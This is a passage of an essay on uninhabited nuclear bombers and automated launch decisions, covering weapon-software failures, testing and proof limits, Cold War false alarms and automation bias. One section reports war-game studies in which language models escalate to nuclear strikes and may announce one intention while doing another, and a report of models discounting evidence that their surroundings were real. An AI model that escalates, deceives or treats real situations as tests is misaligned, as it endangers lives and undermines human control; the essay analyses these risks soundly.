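| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere the GAO gives its speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the battery would have been unable to track a Scud after about 20 hours of running, and it had been running for more than 100.

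The rounding error alone doesn't explain the failure. As Skeel points out, tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same tiny proportion, the error in the difference is negligible. But when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time, and inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a time calculated by the old method from one calculated by the new method, so the errors didn't cancel, as they would have if the programmers had kept the old method everywhere.

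The US Army had most of the information it needed two weeks earlier. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their own batteries because they feared the recorders would shut them down. Programmers wrote a correction, and on 21 February the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

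A correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since experts seriously doubted that Patriots could hit Scuds. The same drift would also barely affect the bomber imagined earlier. After a 72-hour patrol, its clock would be off by a quarter of a second, which at 900 kilometres an hour puts the aircraft about 60 metres from where it should be. The mismatch between design and use would carry over, however. Engineers built the Patriot to stay in one place for a few hours, and a test of that length cannot reveal a fault that takes a day to cause problems.

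Some faults of this kind take months to appear. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a counter in the Boeing 787's generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, which could cut off all electricity from the generators. Airlines can prevent this by switching the aircraft off now and then. If Poseidon really can wait on the seabed for months, its designers would have to find such faults before launch or have the weapon restart its own computer with nobody there to check the result.

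### F-22s at the international date line

In February 2007 a group of F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the F-22's first overseas deployment. Partway across the Pacific they lost navigation and some communications. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprints a CNN interview in which a retired general, Don Sheppard, said that fuel systems had also failed and that attempts to reset the systems had not worked. According to Time, one pilot contacted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, during the flight, but the jets still had to follow their tankers back to Hawaii. Lockheed produced a software patch within 48 hours.

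Time also reported that the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code had no instructions for crossing the date line, where the calendar jumps by a day. Sheppard blamed a mistake in a couple of lines. The US Air Force has not publicly confirmed either version. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), its own account, mentions only a software issue affecting the navigation system, and when FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the service cited operational security. The number of jets is also uncertain, since FlightGlobal counted twelve and Horowitz and colleagues eight. The date line is still the most likely explanation because the fault appeared on the deployment's first attempt to cross it.

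Thomas Christie, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing until 2005, said it was "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything" in software as complex as the F-22's. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) quotes him recalling extensive tests at Edwards and Nellis, air bases in California and Nevada. An aircraft could fly from either base for years without coming near the International Date Line.

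The pilots got home because they could see and follow a tanker. An uncrewed bomber with the same fault would have lost navigation and its link to its operators at the same time, so it could not have followed its stored route home. Designers could give the bomber cameras and a program for following a tanker, but only if they anticipated this failure.

One faulty instrument can destroy a drone. In June 2017, an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, was flying over California. Its crew had switched off two of its four navigation units, which was standard procedure. Air Force Times' *Faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive, break apart* (2018) reports that one of the remaining two began producing bad data less than an hour later. The aircraft did not detect this. It rolled almost upside down, which a pilot on board would have seen by looking out of a window, and dived so fast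 that it broke up.

### Correct code, mistaken instructions

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that lands itself. The army wanted to use rough airstrips, which might break a switch on the wheels, so the manufacturer had software infer touchdown from height and acceleration instead. The software then lowers the nose to put weight on the steerable nosewheel.

On 16 October 2014 a Watchkeeper drone was landing in turbulence at an airfield in Wales when its computer wrongly registered a touchdown three to five metres above the runway. The computer lowered the nose, and the aircraft dived into the ground. FlightGlobal reports that the system indicated to the crew that the drone had landed. They learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

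A second Watchkeeper crashed in much the same way at Boscombe Down in southern England on 2 November 2015. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes cloud below 30 metres and two landing attempts that the aircraft aborted automatically. The crew discussed this with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected "master override", which prevents automatic aborts. On the third approach the drone pitched down seven metres above the runway and struck it at 35 degrees.

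The computer had registered the aircraft as on the ground while it was still about 100 metres up. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the beams of both laser altimeters had bounced off the cloud, and each gave a height of less than a metre. The software could abort a landing if the two readings differed, but they matched. The inquiry found that the computer had not compared the readings with air pressure or satellite navigation, either of which could have exposed the error.

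Investigators of the first crash wrote that the computer had worked "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, called its logic "not fit for purpose", according to International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. The designers wanted the computer to recognise when the drone was on the ground, but the rule they wrote amounted to checking that it was low and had steady vertical acceleration, which is equivalent in good weather.

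The contractor, Thales UK, knew about the weather problem. It had limited its own landings in low cloud since 2013 but had not told the army's operators at Boscombe Down. Two of the crew's override functions were also swapped, which the inquiry's description of the system lists as a known problem.

The imagined bomber's rule for striking back could go wrong in the same way. A leader means "attack if the enemy has destroyed us". An engineer has to turn that into conditions a computer can check, perhaps a flash, a tremor and six hours without a signal. Even if the code follows the rule correctly, a lightning strike, an earthquake and a broken antenna could together trigger an attack.

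The mission file is also a set of instructions, and planners write a new one for each flight. In December 1999, a Global Hawk cut a flight short and landed safely at Edwards. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the aircraft then received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots. The command came from a backup landing plan whose taxi instructions nobody had validated. The aircraft accelerated, turned right as if it had just taken off, and ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand. On nuclear patrols, aircraft would use the lost-link and diversion plans least, so mistakes in those parts of the file could go unnoticed longest.

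Another Global Hawk had crashed that March because it obeyed a valid command, as its designers intended. A team at Nellis was testing the code that ends a flight and did not know that the drone was over California, high enough to receive the signal. The drone had no crew to disregard the command, and nobody on the ground could override it.

### Tight coupling and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event directly causes the next with little slack. Horowitz and colleagues describe slack as time, visibility and the opportunity for a person to step in. Small faults can then combine faster than anyone can understand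 them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, and he thought the world should give up nuclear weapons partly for this reason.

The crash at Boscombe Down fits his description well. Low cloud, two altimeters that gave false readings, an override and a rule about touchdown were each survivable alone. They occurred together on an approach that lasted 62 seconds from its starting point to impact, and the crew did not know how the landing logic would handle the combination.

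A nuclear patrol would be loosely coupled most of the time. While an aircraft circles with hours of fuel left, its operators have time to investigate a strange reading. But once a lost-link timer runs out or an attack order arrives, each step can trigger the next within seconds. Designers can restore some slack by making the aircraft wait at a set point for a new order. Automation usually removes that slack, partly because saving time is one reason to automate.

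Perrow's theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. If a system runs for forty years without a disaster, a believer can say that the normal accident is still to come. American nuclear weapons have been in crashes and fires without an accidental nuclear explosion, which suggests that engineering can do more to prevent disasters than Perrow allowed, although luck probably helped.

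His warning that safety devices can cause accidents has better support. NASA once flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, so that an error in one would not be fatal. Every software problem in those tests came from the program that managed the two versions, rather than from the control software, which was simpler.

### Three billion hours of testing

Engineers would run out of time before they could find all such faults by testing. Civil aviation authorities generally require that a failure that would destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A government might want the same assurance that its bomber's software won't release a weapon unintentionally.

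If failures occur at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers must run the software without a failure for long enough that a program with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/r. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure.

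| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | On one aircraft | On 1,000 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Ordinary accident records are enough to measure failure rates around one in 100,000 hours, which is how the US Air Force knows how often its drones crash, but they are not enough to measure rates near one in a billion hours. If the software fails and programmers repair it, testers have to start counting again because the repaired program is a new one. Dhahran is a good reason not to count the hours from before a repair. The Pentagon's one-in-a-billion limit for premature detonation is stricter than one in a billion per hour, because it covers a weapon's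 whole lifetime.

Cheap computing weakens this argument somewhat. A million simulated aircraft would accumulate three billion hours in about four months, or sooner if the simulators ran faster than real time. But those hours are evidence of reliability only if the simulated world resembles the real one, and programmers can include only what they have thought of. The F-22 would have passed every time in a simulated Pacific without the International Date Line, and the Watchkeeper would have passed in a simulation where laser beams went through clouds.

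Testers cannot check software in every possible situation. The collision-avoidance system in airliners, only one part of their automation, has an estimated 10^40 possible states. At a billion states a second, checking them all would take more than 10^23 years.

Smaller programs are easier to check. Horowitz and colleagues note that NASA eliminated errors in its space shuttle software by having teams of engineers laboriously check it. The shuttle had about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million. A government that insisted on an uninhabited nuclear bomber would do best to put the code that can arm or release the weapon in a tiny separate program, isolated from all other software.

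### What a proof can guarantee

Engineers can go beyond testing with a formal proof. They specify mathematically what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code does it for every possible input, including those no tester would think of. Klein and colleagues did this for the core of an operating system in *seL4* (2009). The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took around 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which should greatly reduce the work required.

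For the bomber, engineers might prove that the software never sends a release signal unless it has received a valid order that nobody has cancelled. A sound proof would be far better evidence than any number of test flights, because it would show that no sequence of messages or expired timers can make the program break this rule.

Trying to prove the software correct might well have exposed two of the faults described above. If engineers had tried to prove that the Patriot's timing stayed accurate over 100 hours of running, they would have failed and found out why. But they would have had to specify 100 hours, and the designers expected the system to run for only a few. Similarly, trying to prove that the F-22's navigation worked for every position and date would probably have exposed the date-line problem.

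The Watchkeeper's landing software could have passed formal verification, because a proof shows only that code follows its specification, and in those crashes the specification was wrong. A proof also assumes that the processor carries out instructions correctly and that sensors stay within stated limits. An altimeter that measures the distance to a cloud instead of the ground violates the assumption about sensors. A proof that the software accepts only valid orders would not rule out an order sent by mistake with the right key.

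### Software that learns from examples

Learned software has no line-by-line specification, which removes one source of error but also means engineers have no specification to search for gaps. Lin describes machine learning as fundamentally statistical, and it works best when new cases resemble its training examples. When they do not, a learned program may confidently give a wrong answer that looks no different from a right one. Lin stresses that people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against some known truth.

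Hardly any verified data exist on nuclear attacks. The only two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, took place in August 1945, before satellites or digital warning networks existed, and no sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, which could help a program learn to recognize an explosion in seismometer or satellite data, but not to tell an attack from an accident.

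Designers would have to train a program on simulations and exercises, so it would learn to recognise what they expect an attack to look like. Lin judges that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape behind the American false alarm of 1979 for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains the same sensor readings as an attack, so telling them apart requires information from beyond the sensors. A program trained on such exercises would be even less likely to tell them apart, because its designers would have labelled those readings as an attack.

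Lin offers several tests for how risky a use of AI is. A use is safer if mistakes do little harm, if companies already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output and a clear correct answer to compare it with. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and if something independent can prevent the worst consequences. Using AI to predict when an engine part will fail does well on most of these tests. Using a machine-learning program aboard a bomber to judge whether war has begun does badly on nearly all of them. It might pass the last test if the warhead still needed a code that only a person on the ground could send.

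General-purpose models have improved greatly, but they are less consistent than their best scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

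Those figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong. A program made for one sensor might also be more consistent than a model that answers questions about everything. Still, the consistency test is closer to the task on a patrol, where software watching for an attack has to answer the same question thousands of times under slightly different conditions, and a single wrong "yes" could start a nuclear war.

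### Language models in war games

No public evidence shows a language model deciding whether to release a nuclear weapon. Lin writes that the public does not know how any state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran a simulation with eight fictional nations. The same model controlled all eight for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. They tested five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and they often built up arms even from the neutral start. Nuclear strikes were rare and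 came mostly from a version of GPT-4 whose output gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one of them. This version lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate the same teams. Humans and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious weakness in a substitute for human judgement.

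In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and do something else, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out strategic attacks were rare, but no model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when given a deadline.

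There are good reasons not to read the 95% figure as a forecast. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since surpassed all three that played. The models chose from a menu that listed nuclear options in order of escalation, and their training presumably included a good deal of Cold War strategy and fiction in which leaders escalate step by step. The games were also simulations, so no one died when a model chose to fire.

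The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) made two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier war game, which reduced escalation substantially. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. This is encouraging for a planner who wants an adviser, but less so for anyone thinking of putting a model on a craft that nobody can reach, because if small changes in the set-up can reduce escalation, others might increase it.

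Even if a model fires freely in war games because it recognizes them as games, it is safe in the real world only if it can reliably tell the two apart. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models, when told they were in a simulation, had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

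## Comparing the machine with the crew it replaces

A machine that cannot tell a simulation from an attack is worse than a crew only if the crew can. On 9 November 1979, American officers had to make that distinction when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on their screens. By the end of 1983, people in both the United States and the Soviet Union had faced further serious false alarms. One rough test of whether those people made a difference is to ask what a simple launch rule would have done with the same signals.

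American early warning used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile itself. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, combined the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and one in the Pentagon. When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call. They could raise it to a second level, which brought in senior commanders, and a third, which brought in the president.

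In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine calls in the eighteen months to June 1980. Officers held another 147 calls, about one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the second level and none reached the third.

### A simulated attack, November 1979

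The alarm of 9 November began when test data got into NORAD's live display, which then showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the event to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who also received data directly from the satellites and radars, had noticed that these were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

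NORAD launched ten fighters in the meantime, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* has a different account, in which missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

The test data imitated a large Soviet attack, so the pattern on the screen did not reveal the error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start partly because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. A machine reading only the display would not have had that information. But knowledge of the wider context could also have misled people at a worse time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises Scott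 Sagan's argument that officials might have been jumpier during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles.

The National Security Archive describes test software whose output moved into the regular display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce, though many accounts blame a technician for loading a training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

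Brown told Carter that new restrictions on the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. But on two successive days the following March, test data again entered the warning system as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In one case, a computer treated a simulated target as real. In the other, someone at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The staff knew tests were under way and recognised both errors immediately.

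### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody reacted. A much longer failure began at about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June. SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first signal, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes,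 the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had already landed. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and they differed between command posts. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference call to the second level, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had judged the data false.

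NORAD then reran the same equipment to find the fault. On 6 June the error returned, and a program engineers had installed to catch it did not catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles and the Pentagon's showed six. SAC again sent its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD rejected the data almost at once, but SAC kept its crews on alert until 17 minutes after the first signal.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs these events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) and concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers could see sensor data that contradicted the display but still gave the display a great deal of weight because they were following checklists. He suggests it might have helped if a checklist had let them answer that they did not trust the system and had no idea why it was behaving that way.

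SAC's actions support his argument. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack, so at that step a person was following the kind of rule that a very simple machine would follow. SAC told its duty officers only afterwards to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater defended the original order as prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and their crews could not attack without further orders. Podvig accepts that starting the engines was reversible, but finds it hard to justify on 6 June, when everybody knew that the system was producing errors.

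Official assessments of the danger varied. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, because "the human part" had correctly evaluated the data. GAO wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing problems at more than $16 million.

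### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a period of high political tension. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The satellite system had registered five American intercontinental missiles, and the computer rated the alarm at its highest confidence level.

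Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty, according to Horowitz and colleagues. He reported a malfunction because five missiles seemed too few for an American attack and he doubted the satellite technology. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov also knew the software unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's programs. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. An officer who knew the system only from a manual might have had less reason to doubt it.

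Petrov could report an alarm but could not launch anything. The computer sent the warning up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before retaliating. If everyone had believed the satellites, the General Staff would most likely have issued a preliminary command to prepare its forces to retaliate. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably wrong.

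### What a launch rule would have done

The table compares two rules that a machine with authority to attack could have applied to the same signals. The crude rule needs only one report of incoming missiles. The other requires a satellite and a radar to detect the missiles independently.

| Alarm | Signal | How long it lasted | What showed it to be false | One-report rule | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
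| 9 November 1979 | Over 200 missiles from submarines | Six to eight minutes | Nothing on satellites or radars | Attacks | Waits |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | 33 minutes | No sensor data, and numbers that made no sense | Attacks | Waits |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon | 17 minutes | No sensor data, and a known fault | Attacks | Waits |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles | Some minutes | Too few missiles, and nothing on radar | Attacks | Waits |

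The crude rule would have started four nuclear attacks in less than four years. The two-sensor rule would have started none, so it does as well as the people did in these cases. American designers had made comparing satellites with radars a basic feature of the warning system years before, so the two-sensor rule does not depend on hindsight. A fair comparison would therefore include it as well as the crude rule.

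The test is also unfair to people because every alarm in the table was false, so a machine that never attacked would get a perfect score. We can't tell from these cases which rules would recognise a real attack, as the "always" half of the always/never dilemma requires.

Alarms set off by real objects are harder for the two-sensor rule to handle. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon detected a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, took the call and wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes". Under the two-sensor rule, the machine would probably have waited, because a dead rocket gives off no engine heat for a satellite to detect.

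The machine might have failed on 15 March 1980. Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training, and GAO reported that the early estimate of where one might land included the United States. These were real missiles with hot engines, so a satellite and a radar could both have confirmed the launch. To avoid a mistake, the machine would have had to determine where the missiles were going or why Soviet forces had fired them. The false alarm of 1995 also came from a real launch, that of a Norwegian rocket.

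A designer could borrow Petrov's reasoning and program the machine to ignore any attack with fewer than, say, fifty missiles. But the faulty chip produced false counts of 200 and 2,020, well above that threshold, and an enemy who learned of the threshold could stay below it. Waiting for a nuclear explosion before launching would have prevented all these mistakes, as long as the machine had its own sensors to detect one. A machine that relied on the Pentagon's display on 3 June would have received a false report that 220 missiles had already landed.

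Even the two-sensor rule would be difficult to apply on an uninhabited bomber. Far out over an ocean, the bomber would not have its own early-warning satellites or giant radars, so it would depend on messages from a command post. In June 1980 the satellites, the radars and NORAD's analysis all worked, but the equipment that prepared the messages was faulty. To properly compare the two sensors' reports, the bomber would have to receive them by separate routes that did not share such equipment.

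The people who recognised these false alarms worked in warning centres, and they would still be there if a government removed the crews from its bombers. The bomber crews of June 1980 boarded their aircraft and started the engines when told to, much as a computer would have. The false alarms are therefore good evidence for keeping people in early warning, but weak evidence for keeping crews on aircraft that carry nuclear weapons.

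### Crews that did not know, and crews that might not obey

In 2007, a crewed aircraft carried six nuclear missiles out of Minot, North Dakota, by mistake. The crew did not know the weapons were aboard, so they could not guard or disable them. A computer that identified each warhead electronically and blocked takeoff without a matching order might well have prevented the flight.

Having people near a weapon also creates a risk that one of them will use it without permission. Governments sometimes accept more of this risk so that they can still retaliate if their leaders are killed. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to military commanders in various circumstances. With no crew, there are no pilots who might abuse such authority, but a commander on the ground still could.

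The 1962 case of the Soviet submarine B-59 is weak evidence for or against crews, because accounts still differ on how close the submarine came to using a nuclear weapon. When one crew member prevents an attack that another wants to carry out, both sides of this debate can cite the case, since it shows that crews can be a danger as well as a safeguard. Coded locks that need a signal from outside reduce the danger of an unauthorized attack from a crewed craft, and still leave people aboard who might refuse a mistaken order.

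### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People often defer to the machine they are supposed to check. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this automation bias in flight simulations in 1999. Horowitz and colleagues summarise such research as showing that people with a very good but imperfect automated aid tend to make more mistakes. They miss problems the aid does not flag (errors of omission) and follow its advice when their training suggests the aircraft may be in danger (errors of commission).

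The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports an experiment in which pilots said they would not trust an automated warning of an engine fire without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they told the experimenters that there had been supporting evidence when there had been none. If nuclear officers do the same, asking them after an exercise whether they checked the sensors will not reveal that they relied on the warning alone.

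The record of the Patriot air defence system gives reason to doubt that people are more careful with real weapons than in a simulator, where nobody dies. The system's software had let a Scud through at Dhahran in 1991. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision to fire on each aircraft, but they trusted incorrect signals from the automated radar system. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and Army researchers wrote that the operators had in effect ceded control to the machine.

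Automation bias only partly explains the shootdowns. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, blame a mix of human and technical failures, in which operators did not fully understand the system they were supposed to control. Training can address part of this, and Patriot crews now practise for such situations, but the operators in 2003 were in the loop when they fired.

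People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which participants preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm outperform them. Mistakes also made participants lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed troops who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. The troops thought pilots with "skin in the game" would perform better, though there was no evidence for this. Other military personnel dispute the finding and say troops are learning to trust drones. Still, some of the attachment to crewed nuclear bombers may come from the same preference for people over machines, so officers' confidence in crews is not good evidence that crews are safer.

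### An operator on the ground and a person beside the bomb

Supporters of an uninhabited bomber can reply that it would still have human operators. A remote operator may be better able than a pilot to catch some mistakes. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, American command posts kept a voice line open to identify false data quickly. A ground operator could join such a line, consult a colleague and hand over to a fresh shift, which is difficult for two pilots forty hours into a flight. If a false attack order arrived while the link was working, the operator would have at least as good a chance as a pilot of questioning it.

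But people are badly suited to monitoring an automated aircraft. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine perform well for hours, then suddenly recognise a fault and take over correctly. On the imagined 72-hour patrol, operators would spend almost every eight-hour shift watching the aircraft work normally. Over hundreds of patrols, most would never see an emergency outside a simulator, and their skill in handling one could fade. They would also see the aircraft only through its own instruments, so a false reading could mislead both the operator and the flight computer.

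Even crews on board can misunderstand their aircraft's automation. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing everyone aboard, the pilots had manual control but did not understand how the automation would respond.

Having a crew on board matters most when the communications link fails, because the crew can still act when a remote operator can't. Depp and Scharre mention a small US Army drone that flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost communications with it. They argue that nuclear surety requires "direct, physical human control" over a weapon until someone decides to carry out a strike.

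Minot is the obvious objection to this argument, since people had physical control of those missiles and the system of surety still failed. Physical control helps only if the people who have it know what they are carrying and can intervene. When both conditions hold, Depp and Scharre have the better case, because a remote operator cannot intervene if the link fails, however much designers improve the operator's training and instruments.

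### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther proposed a pilotless nuclear bomber in 2009. Ten years later, he and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that stealthy cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and military AI had left American leaders too little time to respond to an attack. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces.

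They also discussed strengthening America's second strike, attacking first on warning that an enemy was preparing to attack, and placing weapons near adversaries' borders to force negotiations. They clearly preferred the AI system. Unlike Perimeter, it would assess incoming weapons itself, so it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. Requiring an explosion was the one condition that would have prevented every mistaken attack in the replay.

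Their concern about time is reasonable, because checking a warning can take people longer than the missile's flight. In 1979 officers needed six to eight minutes to dismiss the simulated attack, and a month earlier Odom had thought he had four or five minutes before a missile struck.

Michael Horowitz, a co-author of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, replied that a country with a secure second strike can retaliate later, so it does not have to respond within minutes. He also pointed out the lack of real attacks to train the machine on. He said the risk of automation bias is that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there is no Petrov.

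Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike comes only after someone has suffered a first. They are right, but an automatic response would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save lives only by deterring an enemy from firing, and submarines that would survive the attack can do that without risking a war over a false alarm. An automatic response would make more sense for a state without such submarines, but that state would probably also have fewer sensors, so its machine would have less information with which to avoid a mistake.

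### Dividing the work between people and machines

Depp and Scharre reject automatic retaliation but would still use AI in nuclear operations. They favour what they call joint cognitive systems, in which machines contribute speed and precision while people supply judgement and an understanding of the wider situation. Details such as the wording of a display matter a great deal. If a program detects that someone is fuelling a missile, the label "fueling" describes what it has found and may lead an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that may be wrong.

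They also raise the possibility of using two AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to check each other as satellites and radars do. This would protect against some errors. But if both systems were trained on simulations that left out the same possibility, they could agree on a wrong answer, and this common-cause failure would look like independent confirmation.

Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to reduce accidents in many parts of nuclear operations, as it has in airliners and power plants, and to give leaders more time in a crisis. NORAD's repairs after June 1980 partly support this view. Engineers added programs that traced each warning through the system to confirm that the output matched the input. They also installed a display of what the other command posts were receiving and an alarm that sounded in NORAD's command post if the system sent out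 numbers of attacking missiles. Before then, officers at NORAD could not see the false warnings they were sending, so they could not have caught them however good their judgement was.

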